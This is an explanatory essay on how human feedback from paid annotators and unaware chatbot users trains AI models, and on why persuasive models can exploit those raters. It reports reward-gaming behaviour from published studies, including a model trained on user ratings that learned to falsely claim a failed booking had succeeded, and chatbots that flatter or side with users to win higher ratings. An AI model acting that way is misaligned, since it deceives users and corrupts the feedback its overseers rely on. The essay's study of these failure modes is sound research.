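# Paid raters and unaware users as sources of AI feedback that a persuasive model can exploit

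## Who rates AI answers and how their ratings train a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text by processing a very large amount of it. After this stage, a model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In much of this later training, people judge the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the ones they approved. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

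Feedback on AI answers comes from two groups. Developers pay contracted annotators, directly or through a supplier, to judge answers under written guidelines. Some annotators are crowdworkers and others are subject experts. Product users use a chatbot for their own purposes, and the developer may collect their clicks or other behaviour and train on that data. Annotators know they are rating answers, but many users don't know that their chats play any part in training. This difference matters once a model becomes persuasive, because an answer can earn a better rating without being a better answer, such as by flattering the reader or sounding more certain than the facts justify. Which group a model can win over more easily depends partly on how each group gives feedback and partly on what the developer does with it.

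### From a rating to a behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training loop in which the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. These ratings seldom come directly from a person, because training needs scores for far more answers than anyone could read. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common approach, in which developers train a second model to predict human preferences and use its predictions as the reward. This second model is called a reward model or preference model.

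The classic material for a reward model is a set of paired comparisons. An annotator sees one prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks the better. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores imply an even split, and a two-point lead for A implies that annotators will choose A 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters, so any benefit that both answers get from a pleasant topic cancels out.

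For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a helpfulness reward model at Meta on pairs of answers that annotators had compared. To train the chatbot, they had its model write four answers to a prompt, scored them with the reward model, and updated the chatbot's model towards the highest-scoring answer. They ran on the order of 10,000 of these steps, with 128 examples in each. To limit drift, they used a penalty that grew as the chatbot model's probabilities moved away from their starting values.

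A user who clicks a thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer, so there is no pair to learn from. Han and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict whether a single answer would get a heart. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. The researchers used a million training examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The classifier estimates the probability p of a heart, and its training penalty is −log p when the answer got a heart and −log(1 − p) when it did not. It can then score any answer, including several answers to the same prompt, and those scores can guide training just as a pairwise reward model's scores do.

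Only about 0.1 per cent of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, so a zero in such data nearly always means that the user did nothing, which doesn't show that they disliked the answer. The researchers raised the share of hearts in the training set to 10 per cent to give the classifier enough of them to learn from. This inflates the predicted odds of a heart about a hundredfold, but it should leave the ranking of answers roughly unchanged, and only the ranking is used to pick the best of four.

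Developers can also train a model on ratings without a reward model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which takes single answers labelled good or bad. KTO raises the probability of the good answers and lowers that of the bad ones, in each case relative to a reference copy of the model. In the paper's version, the developer collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on conversations with the current model, updates the model on them, gives users the new version and repeats the process.

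None of these calculations contains a term for quality. The pairwise formula records only that A won, and the heart classifier records only that a heart arrived. If one answer won because it was correct and another because it made the reader feel clever, the training treats the two wins alike. Williams and colleagues make the general point that a system trained to maximise a signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal by any available means. In one of their experiments, an assistant tries to book a ticket and gets an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to mark the assistant down when it admitted the error, and during training the model came to claim that the booking had succeeded. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because the model's answers vary at random and the update makes the ones that happen to please users more frequent.

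Language models played the users in that experiment, so it demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often real people would reward the same lie. The starting model had been through safety training and behaved almost entirely well, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This partly answers the objection that training can only amplify what a model already does occasionally, and so has little to amplify in a well-behaved model.

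During training, a fixed reward model scores the assistant's answers based on what pleased people earlier, so the assistant can affect a person's judgement only when the developer gathers new ratings. It has more frequent opportunities to do so if the developer continuously collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and retrains on them.

### Contracted annotators

The template for annotation work dates from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers screened candidates by testing how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own and how they handled sensitive material. Those who passed were onboarded, given detailed written instructions and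 could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which produces pairs for comparison efficiently because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Any two annotators agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons, though they could agree and both be wrong.

Annotators have some advantages over ordinary readers: a standard to apply and, usually, a second answer for comparison. But they are often judging a reply to someone else's question and may be unable to find out whether the advice worked. Their time is also short because the developer pays for it, and properly checking the factual claims in a long answer takes much longer than forming an impression of it.

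Meta's more recent practice follows the same basic process. Han and colleagues describe annotators who follow predefined guidelines and choose between pairs of answers, with one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another, built from prompts with harmful intent, for safety. They call these people "expert annotators", which can mean that they are skilled in applying the guidelines or that they know a subject. Developers have lately put more weight on subject knowledge, because when a model answers questions in medicine or law, or writes a long program, a generalist can judge whether the answer reads well but often not whether it is right. Programmers, physicians and other specialists now do part of the rating. They cost more per hour, so the developer gets fewer judgements for the same money.

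Annotators work on real users' chats as well as invented prompts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers and found that Google and OpenAI both describe human review of users' chats for model training. It also cites press interviews in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that could identify the user. In such cases, the reviewer judges a conversation that someone else had with the model.

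Models now do much of the judging and writing that people used to do. A developer can write principles for good behaviour and have a model generate training examples from them, or have a model compare answers in place of a human annotator. Sharma and colleagues, a team that included two Anthropic researchers, note that training today often includes such synthetic data, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". OpenAI starts from ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then combines reward signals from a variety of sources. Developers rarely publish how much weight human ratings carry in any current model.

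### Product users

About half of American adults now use chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). ChatGPT had 700 million users by August 2025, according to an OpenAI figure that King and colleagues cite.

These people give some feedback explicitly, through deliberate judgements such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers shown side by side. The rest is implicit, meaning behaviour that the developer interprets as approval. Han and colleagues list several possible signals, including whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. They also count hearts as implicit, although pressing and holding a message to pick a heart looks more like a deliberate judgement.

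The two kinds of signal overlap, because developers may choose an explicit signal for its link with behaviour. Han and colleagues compared hearts and thumbs by how well each predicted that a new user would still be active in the second week. Users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same difference went with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who like the product may give more hearts, but the result was part of the researchers' case for training on hearts.

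User approval can shape a chatbot even when no rating enters the training data. Before a release, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test, a trial in which different users get different versions, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A version that users like is more likely to be released. Meta's researchers found that their heart classifier could predict the results of such tests. Across ten model versions, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. They recommend using the score, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. At OpenAI, a few specialists on staff also talk to each model before launch and report how it behaves. Their reports inform the release decision rather than supplying ratings for training.

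Developers pay annotators, but Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback is free and can support continuous training without manual labelling. They add that developers also have a commercial motive, since training for user satisfaction can increase use of the product.

Users supply many more ratings than paid raters do, though the gap is smaller than the number of conversations suggests, because so few users click. Meta's training set held 100,000 examples with hearts. If each was a separate message, then at a rate of one heart per thousand messages, they came from about 100 million messages. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 thumbs-rated interactions with Claude from about a year of use. InstructGPT's reward model, by comparison, was trained on rankings for roughly 33,000 prompts.

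It is harder to say whether annotators or users give better coverage. A developer can direct annotators to whatever it needs, including rare and dangerous requests. Users bring real problems, in circumstances that a contractor would struggle to invent, and they sometimes learn whether an answer worked. But users choose which answers to rate, so a reward model trained on their clicks has the most data on the kinds of conversation that prompt them to click. Meta's hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, in recommendations and in personal writing. Sharma and colleagues warn that thumbs data differs from ordinary traffic and may over-represent problematic interactions. Business customers are also largely missing, because developers typically leave their chats out of training unless the customer agrees.

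### What users know about their part in training

Training on consumers' chats has become the default. King and colleagues read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies do not address the matter, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. Anthropic was the last to change, in 2025. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) had reported that the company did not train on customers' data by default. *Terms of (Ab)Use*, by Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), examined the terms of six services as of November 2025, including the Chinese DeepSeek and the French Mistral. Five stated that the provider trains on chats unless the user opts out, and Google's terms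 did not cover the point.

Some companion services give users even less choice. Only three of the romantic AI platforms examined in *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) offered any way to refuse.

Companies disclose their use of ratings less consistently than their use of chats. Among the policies that King and colleagues coded, only Anthropic's and Google's explicitly named user feedback as a source of training data. OpenAI's and Meta's did not, although OpenAI has said that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and Meta's own researchers trained on heart reactions. Even a careful reader of those two policies could have missed that ratings may be used to train the model.

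Under Anthropic's terms, Pandit and colleagues report, rating an answer with a thumbs up or down sends the conversation to training even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. It treats thumbs ratings in its commercial products in a similar way. Axios reported in 2024 that a dialog box told users about this practice when they gave feedback. People who rate answers may thus be better informed than people who only chat, at least where such a notice appears.

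Two surveys measured how many people know that chatbots can train on their conversations. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey from June and July 2024 of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. It found that 53.8 per cent did not know that their data could improve a model, 35.8 per cent did know, and 10.5 per cent believed that it was not used. Only 14.1 per cent knew that they could opt out. Two years later, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults found that 53 per cent did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo sells a private chat service and so has an interest in the result, and its unweighted sample included people who never use chatbots. The samples and questions differ so much that the near-identical percentages are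 probably a coincidence. In both surveys, a large minority did know.

Smaller studies suggest that this minority understands the basics but is unsure of the details. Participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) broadly understood that training uses people's data, but some doubted that the opt-out switch stops it. Some user comments collected in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) complain that sharing is on by default and that the controls are confusing, so these users must have known about both.

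"Unaware" therefore describes most users, but not all. The two surveys asked about chats and data in general, though, and someone can know that companies train models on conversations without thinking of a heart as feedback used in that training. Meta's researchers observed that people often use the heart to end a conversation warmly, but the training data records it as a rating of the answer.

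## What awareness, guidelines and calibration can and cannot protect against

"Awareness" can mean three things here. A person may know that their reaction is a training signal, as an annotator does when choosing between two answers. They may know how a persuasive tactic works in general, for instance that people think better of those who praise them. Or they may recognise the tactic in an answer as they read it. People who have never heard of RLHF may still spot the flattery in an answer, and knowing that a company trains on their chats doesn't ensure that they will.

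A reader has to recognize a tactic as it happens to resist it deliberately, and a person can have the other kinds of awareness without doing so. An annotator may read about flattery in her guidelines in the morning, then agree that afternoon with an answer that calls the question unusually perceptive. A user may recognize the same sentence as flattery without knowing that his next click could train a model. Knowing about the training is the clearest difference between annotators and users, but it is also the kind of awareness least directly related to the tactic.

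### The persuasion knowledge model

Consumer researchers have spent three decades studying how people get from knowing a tactic to recognising it. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people gradually learn what persuaders want and how they try to get it, and use this knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. A shopper who is told that a coat suits her may take this as an opinion until she remembers that the assistant works on commission. She then sees the remark as a sales technique and reconsiders both the coat and the assistant. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics together with assumptions about what marketers hope to accomplish with them.

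Those assumptions about motive are harder to apply to a chatbot. Most adults are quick to suspect someone on commission, but a chatbot earns no commission and can flatter without planning to. The company does gain from satisfied users, but it doesn't appear to be the one talking, so a reader who looks for a motive may find none and believe the praise.

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that whether people use what they know about persuasion depends on how easily an ulterior motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. In their experiments, people evaluated a salesperson either as the target of the persuasion, with their minds occupied, or as observers who were free to pay attention. When the ulterior motive was obvious, both groups used their knowledge of persuasion. When it was less obvious, the busy targets were less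 likely to use it, and they judged the salesperson more sincere than the observers did. A chatbot user who is focused on solving a problem and sees no salesperson is much like the busy target.

Whether people guard against influence also depends on whether they recognise it. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) contrast overt persuasion attempts, which people tend to filter through their persuasion knowledge, with subtler influences that change people's behaviour without their awareness. People are more likely to be suspicious of an advertisement than of a helpful answer to their own question.

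### Addressee and onlooker

Raters differ in position as well as in knowledge. A rater can be the addressee, the person an answer is written for, or an onlooker, a third party who judges it from outside. Campbell and Kirmani's results give some reason to expect onlookers to be harder to persuade. But Campbell and Kirmani attribute this to onlookers' spare mental capacity, which an annotator working against the clock may lack.

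Being an onlooker should protect an annotator from some tactics more than others. Praise for a stranger's business plan gives the annotator no pleasure, and any rapport a chatbot built over forty messages was with someone else. But confident wording and the omission of inconvenient details can work on anyone who doesn't know the facts. Omissions may mislead annotators more easily than users. A user who asks about his own boiler knows what he has already tried and may notice that the answer ignores it, whereas the annotator knows only what the user typed.

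### From noticing a tactic to lowering the rating

A rater who recognises a persuasive tactic still has to allow for its effect on her opinion and then adjust her rating accordingly, and she can fail at either step.

To discount flattery accurately, a rater would need to know what she would have thought of the answer without it. She can only guess, so she may adjust too little, or adjust so much that she penalises a correct answer for a polite opening. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes a review by the psychologists Wilson and Brekke of studies that warned people about biasing information or drew their attention to it. The results appear contradictory, since awareness removed the bias in some studies while people adjusted too little in others.

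Warnings given in advance have mixed effects as well. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined the research on telling people that a persuasive appeal is coming. Warned people resisted when the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences, or when they went on to receive the appeal. On less involving topics, a warning made them agree more with the appeal before they received it. An annotator seldom cares much about a stranger's question, but she does go on to read the answer, so these results suggest a warning should help her. However, the studies measured people's attitudes, and an annotator who rejects an answer's conclusion won't necessarily give the answer a lower rating.

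A rater may discount flattery and still give a rating that rewards it. Both answers in a pair may flatter, so that choosing either one rewards flattery. An annotator whose employer compares her ratings with her colleagues' has a reason to enter the choice she expects them to make. A user can see through a compliment, enjoy it anyway and click the heart, which isn't dishonest because the heart isn't a rating of accuracy. Conversely, a reader may mark down a gushing answer because it is tiresome, without recognizing the gushing as a tactic. Asking raters whether they noticed something is therefore a poor substitute for looking at their ratings, and only the ratings reach the reward model.

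### Some hard cases

A contractor reviewing somebody else's chat is paid and knows they are giving feedback, while a user who keeps coming back is unpaid, unaware of giving feedback, and the person the model is addressing. Many raters fall between these two. Volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Opt-in testers agree to try an unreleased version and know that the developer is watching.

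| Rater | Knows that the reaction is a signal? | Detailed guidelines? | Position | How a discount can reach the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor judging a stranger's chat | Yes | Yes | Onlooker | A lower mark, or a choice of the other answer |
| Crowdworker who holds the conversation, then rates it | Yes | Yes | Addressee | A lower mark, or a choice of the other answer |
| Chatbot Arena volunteer | Knows it is a vote, perhaps not every use of it | No | Addressee | A vote for the other model |
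| User pressing thumbs-up | Perhaps | No | Addressee | A thumbs-down, or no click |
| User whose return visits count | Probably not | No | Addressee | Staying away |
| Opt-in tester | Knows of the observation, perhaps not what counts | Perhaps a short briefing | Addressee | Comments, clicks or staying away |

The crowdworker who holds the conversation has the same protections as the contractor, except distance from the conversation. The model's compliments are addressed to her, and she may reveal things about herself that it can respond to. But she has less at stake than a real user, since she may have invented the problem for the job and not care about the business plan the model praises.

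Chatbot Arena would be a useful place to test whether awareness alone protects raters from persuasion, because its volunteers know they are judging and can compare two answers, but nobody has trained them or checked their work. If knowing that they are judging is enough, they should resist persuasion about as well as contractors who hold their own conversations. If guidelines and calibration provide most of the protection, the volunteers should be closer to ordinary users.

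A user who presses thumbs-up makes a deliberate judgement, even if he means it as a thank-you, and he can discount flattery when he makes it. A return visit includes no such judgement. A user who spots the flattery, disregards it and comes back the next day because the chatbot is good with spreadsheets leaves the same record as a user who came back for the flattery. Telling both users that their visits count as feedback would inform them, but leaving would be their only way to express what they know.

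An opt-in tester knows she is being studied, but she is still using the product for her own purposes and may forget about the study while absorbed in a task. She may also focus on the features she believes are being tested and miss a change in the model's tone.

### The argument for paid raters

The case for trusting paid raters is that persuasion fails on them, or at least fails more often than on users, for three reasons. Raters know they are judging, so they read critically. Their guidelines list the faults to look for. Calibration removes the remaining error, because raters all rate the same practice answers and the developer corrects or drops those whose ratings stray too far from the reference ratings.

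Knowing that one is judging, however, gives no special insight into what is moving the judgement. For Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, 118 psychology students watched a seven-minute interview with a Belgian instructor and then rated him. Half saw him act warmly and show respect for his students, and half saw him act coldly and distrust them. The warm version scored 5.48 for likability on an eight-point scale and the cold one 3.18. The difference carried over to things that his manner should not have affected. Most students who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Their ratings of his mannerisms and accent moved in the same direction. Another 34 students watched the recordings with the sound off and rated his looks and mannerisms almost equally in both, so those had not really changed. (The silent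 version couldn't rule out that he had softened his accent.)

The researchers asked some of the students whether liking or disliking the instructor had influenced their ratings. Most said no, and most still said no in conversation afterwards. Other students were asked whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version believed these traits had made them like him less, which is roughly the reverse of what happened. The students were onlookers and knew they were raters, as contractors are, and these two conditions supposedly protect contractors.

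*Nature and consequences of halo error*, a critical review, argues that studies of halo effects often fail to separate a rater's error from a genuine link between good qualities. That objection is weaker against an experiment in which the same man played both parts. A better defense of paid raters is that the students had no guidelines and were judging how appealing an accent is, which has no correct answer, whereas an annotator can check a date or run a piece of code. I think this defense succeeds, but it depends on the guidelines for protection and gives up the premise that knowing one is judging helps much on its own.

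With a guideline against flattery, an annotator knows what to look for but not how far the flattery has already swayed her. Guidelines can also miss omissions, since there may be no words on the page to flag. Still, there is good evidence that instructions can reduce bias. In *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) invited researchers to submit short interventions and tested 30 of them on more than 20,000 people. Participants decided which applicants to admit to an imaginary honour society. For each applicant, they saw two grade averages, an interview score, the strength of a recommendation letter and an irrelevant photograph. Because some applicants were objectively better qualified, the team could separate noise (errors of any kind) from bias (errors that favoured attractive people).

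Four of the 30 interventions worked. Two reduced both noise and bias, one reduced only noise, and one reduced only bias. The most effective ones mostly gave people a concrete strategy for attending to the relevant criteria. None of the 30 was allowed to mention attractiveness, so a guideline may help even against a tactic it doesn't name. The four also worked when the irrelevant information was political affiliation, and with people who reported hiring experience. Roy and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which judging candidates side by side eliminated gender bias in hypothetical selection decisions. This favours annotators, who usually have a second answer to compare.

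But 26 interventions failed, including some that closely resembled the successful ones, so we can't assume a sensible-looking guideline works without testing it. The task was also easier than rating a chatbot in one respect, because participants could ignore the photograph and read the grades. In an AI answer, the confident tone and the factual claim are often in the same sentence, and the annotator has to check the claim herself.

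### Why agreement does not remove a shared error

Calibration and agreement checks are good at catching erratic raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points, and concluded that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them and had formed one on the spot in another 14. If such errors scatter evenly, averaging many ratings cancels them out.

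Inconsistent annotators' ratings don't always scatter evenly around those of consistent annotators. In a second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

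Consistency checks also miss people who are consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Someone who always rewards comfort over information will pass every repeat test. A persuasive tactic can produce the same pattern, because if a flattering answer appeals to an annotator today, it will probably appeal to her next month and to her colleague.

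Adding more votes makes matters worse when a tactic misleads most annotators. If each annotator independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the worse answer, a majority of three will choose it about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. Agreement rises along with the error, so the data looks cleaner to the developer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through what happens to a shared error during training. Their own concern is stress. They hypothesise that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation. Suppose that annotators would normally prefer answer A with probability p₀, and that in a fraction f of the ratings some condition raises that probability by δ. The share of choices for A in the whole dataset is then

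p̄ = p₀ + fδ

The number of ratings does not appear in the formula. If p₀ is 50 per cent and the chance of favouring A rises by 15 percentage points in a fifth of ratings, A wins 53 per cent of the time. Collecting a hundred times as many ratings would only give a more precise estimate of that 53 per cent.

A reward model that exactly fits this result scores A about 0.12 points higher than the other answer, when the two should score the same. Training the chatbot can then enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of A relative to the other answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 1, the odds rise by 13 per cent, and with λ at 0.1 they more than triple.

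Annotators who share a supplier, a set of instructions and a schedule may also make similar errors, which makes a shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey statistics, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members' ratings are. With groups of 200 and ρ at 0.1, the correction is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The standard error on an even split grows from about 1.6 percentage points to about 7, so a three-point shift can't be distinguished from sampling error.

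These figures are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters, and nobody has directly measured ρ for this kind of annotation. But they note that the algebra applies to any systematic shift in preferences, not only one caused by stress. A persuasive tactic causes such a shift if it moves most annotators the same way.

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how well it predicts human ratings held out of its training. This test would not expose the problem if those ratings come from the same population of annotators, because they contain the same error, and a reward model that has learned the error will score well for reproducing it.

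Calibration can catch errors that annotators share if it compares their ratings with a correct answer rather than with each other. That answer has to come from something a persuasive tactic cannot influence, such as running the program or checking the claim against a reliable record. If senior annotators set the reference ratings just by reading the answers, newcomers learn to make the same mistakes. A developer could also plant pairs of answers that are identical except for one flattering sentence. A consistent preference for the flattering version would measure the shared error directly, though only for tactics that somebody has thought to test.

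Even if all three protections worked as intended, persuasion could still succeed on annotators, because the tactics change during training. Once guidelines teach annotators to penalise open flattery, training favours whatever tactics still work on them. Users may also be better protected than annotators in one respect, because they sometimes discover that an answer was false. This helps only if they rate the answer after finding out, rather than pressing thumbs-up as soon as it appears.

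## Whether raters and users notice flattery

Chatbots also praise work that deserves it, so a reader who wants to discount flattery first has to distinguish it from deserved praise. Flattery should still be the easiest persuasive tactic to notice, because everyone has encountered it from other people. Most people think they can tell a sincere compliment from a manipulative one, according to Scientific American.

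Flattery here means praise or validation of a person that the facts do not warrant. If a student's proof is correct, a chatbot that praises her for it is not flattering her. Agreeing with a user who says that the Danube flows through Vienna isn't flattery either, even if the agreement pleases him.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for sycophancy, which includes unwarranted agreement as well as flattery. An answer is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (a belief, a preference or an opinion of himself), the answer shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the answer less sound. Suppose a man is proud of a business plan that doesn't budget for rent. An answer that congratulates him on finishing the plan is polite if it then mentions the rent and sycophantic if it doesn't. Li and colleagues tried the test on 48 items with structured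 guidelines and describe the evidence as preliminary.

Their test excludes flattery that leaves the user no worse off, but such flattery matters for ratings. For example, an answer passes if it opens with "What a perceptive question!" and is then complete and correct. The compliment is still flattery if the question was ordinary, and if it gets extra hearts, training will make such compliments more frequent.

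Flattery can also be harder to spot than it seems. Praise for a novel is flattery only if the novel doesn't deserve it, so a reader has to judge the novel before she can judge the praise. An annotator who is short of time will probably notice gushing, which she can recognise without judging the novel, but miss that measured, specific praise for a mediocre book is also flattery.

### Praise that works on people who see through it

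Psychologists treat flattery as a form of ingratiation, an attempt to influence people by becoming more likeable to them. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined the existing research and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people evaluated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked him. Both effects depended on the tactic and on how transparent it seemed.

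An annotator who compares two answers for helpfulness is evaluating performance, whereas a user who sends a heart may just be showing that they like the chatbot. If Gordon's result carries over to chatbots, flattery should increase the number of hearts more than it sways annotators' choices.

Later meta-analyses estimated the size of the effect at work. Higgins and colleagues (2003) found a correlation between ingratiation and ratings of 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies. For structured job interviews, Levashina and colleagues (2014) found a correlation of 0.13 between ratings and tactics that focus on the other person, such as compliments. Structured interviews are a little like annotation because the interviewer follows a fixed procedure, so the lower figure gives some support to the view that guidelines help. But it comes from a different set of studies, and the correlation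 was still positive.

People also respond to flattery from computers. B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass reported in 1997 that people thought better of a computer that praised them, even when they knew the praise did not depend on how well they had done.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta reached a similar conclusion about advertising in *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010). According to Medical Economics, 55 students received an overly flattering mailing from a shop. Although the shop had an obvious motive to flatter them, they rated it higher, both when they had to answer quickly and when the researchers asked again a few days later. The effect was stronger in students who had been criticising themselves and weaker in those who had been affirming their own worth.

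Chan and Sengupta explain such results with the theory of dual attitudes, which holds that a person can have both a considered and a spontaneous opinion of the same thing. A customer may decide that the shop is being manipulative and still feel a little warmer towards it. The spontaneous opinion seems more likely to determine whether a user taps a heart than which answer an annotator chooses after a careful comparison. This is a reason to expect annotators to discount flattery more than users do, at least when they have time to think. The result for self-critical students also suggests that users who come to a chatbot for reassurance are especially easy to influence with flattery.

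### What happened when chatbots took the user's side

The main evidence on chatbots comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models endorse a user's actions. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dubious actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

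These rates count only answers that clearly took a side. For the requests for advice, a typical model gave 885 such answers, fewer than a third of the total. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants read a dilemma from the forum, imagined they had posted it, and read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum that the poster was wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. The table gives the effect of the affirming replies relative to the critical ones.

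| Measure | Imagined dilemma, 804 people | Imagined dilemma, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

In the first of these experiments, belief in being right rose from roughly 3.3 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, so the average participant went from thinking the poster was somewhat in the wrong to thinking the poster was somewhat in the right. Trust in the adviser rose by 6 to 9 per cent, and people who had discussed their own conflict were 13 per cent more inclined to use the affirming chatbot again. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent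 of those who had read affirming ones.

The row on quality matters most for training, since developers collect similar ratings. But the experiments do not show how much of that difference is a reward for flattery. The preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) says the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have given it lower ratings for scolding them. The researchers had no neutral version for comparison, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

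#### Whether participants could tell

Stanford's account of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), reports that participants considered the affirming and critical chatbots equally objective, and presents this as a sign that users could not tell when a chatbot was being too agreeable. According to the preprint, participants' written impressions mentioned objectivity about as often for either version, and some participants called the affirming chatbot "fair" or "free from bias".

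This is indirect evidence that people fail to notice flattery. Each person saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with, and someone could notice that a chatbot was kind and still call it fair. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, gave a more qualified view in Stanford's account, saying that users know models flatter but don't know that the flattery is making them more self-centred and more dogmatic about morals. In the terms used earlier, they know about the tactic but underestimate its effect on themselves.

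The wording of the replies may help explain this. Models seldom told users outright that they were right. When one user asked whether he had been wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he had no job, the model called his behaviour "unconventional" and traced it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". A reader could take this reply for analysis because it contains no compliment of the kind that people learn to distrust.

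Cheng and colleagues tested whether tone matters in the experiment with 804 people by having a model rewrite each reply in the manner of a close friend, which gave them a warm and a neutral version of the same content. Tone made no detectable difference to how right participants felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how highly they rated the reply. Warmth can still win people over in other ways, particularly over many conversations. A developer who trained a model to drop its exclamation marks but keep taking the user's side would therefore remove the visible sign of the problem and leave the effect in place. A guideline that tells annotators to penalise effusive language has the same weakness.

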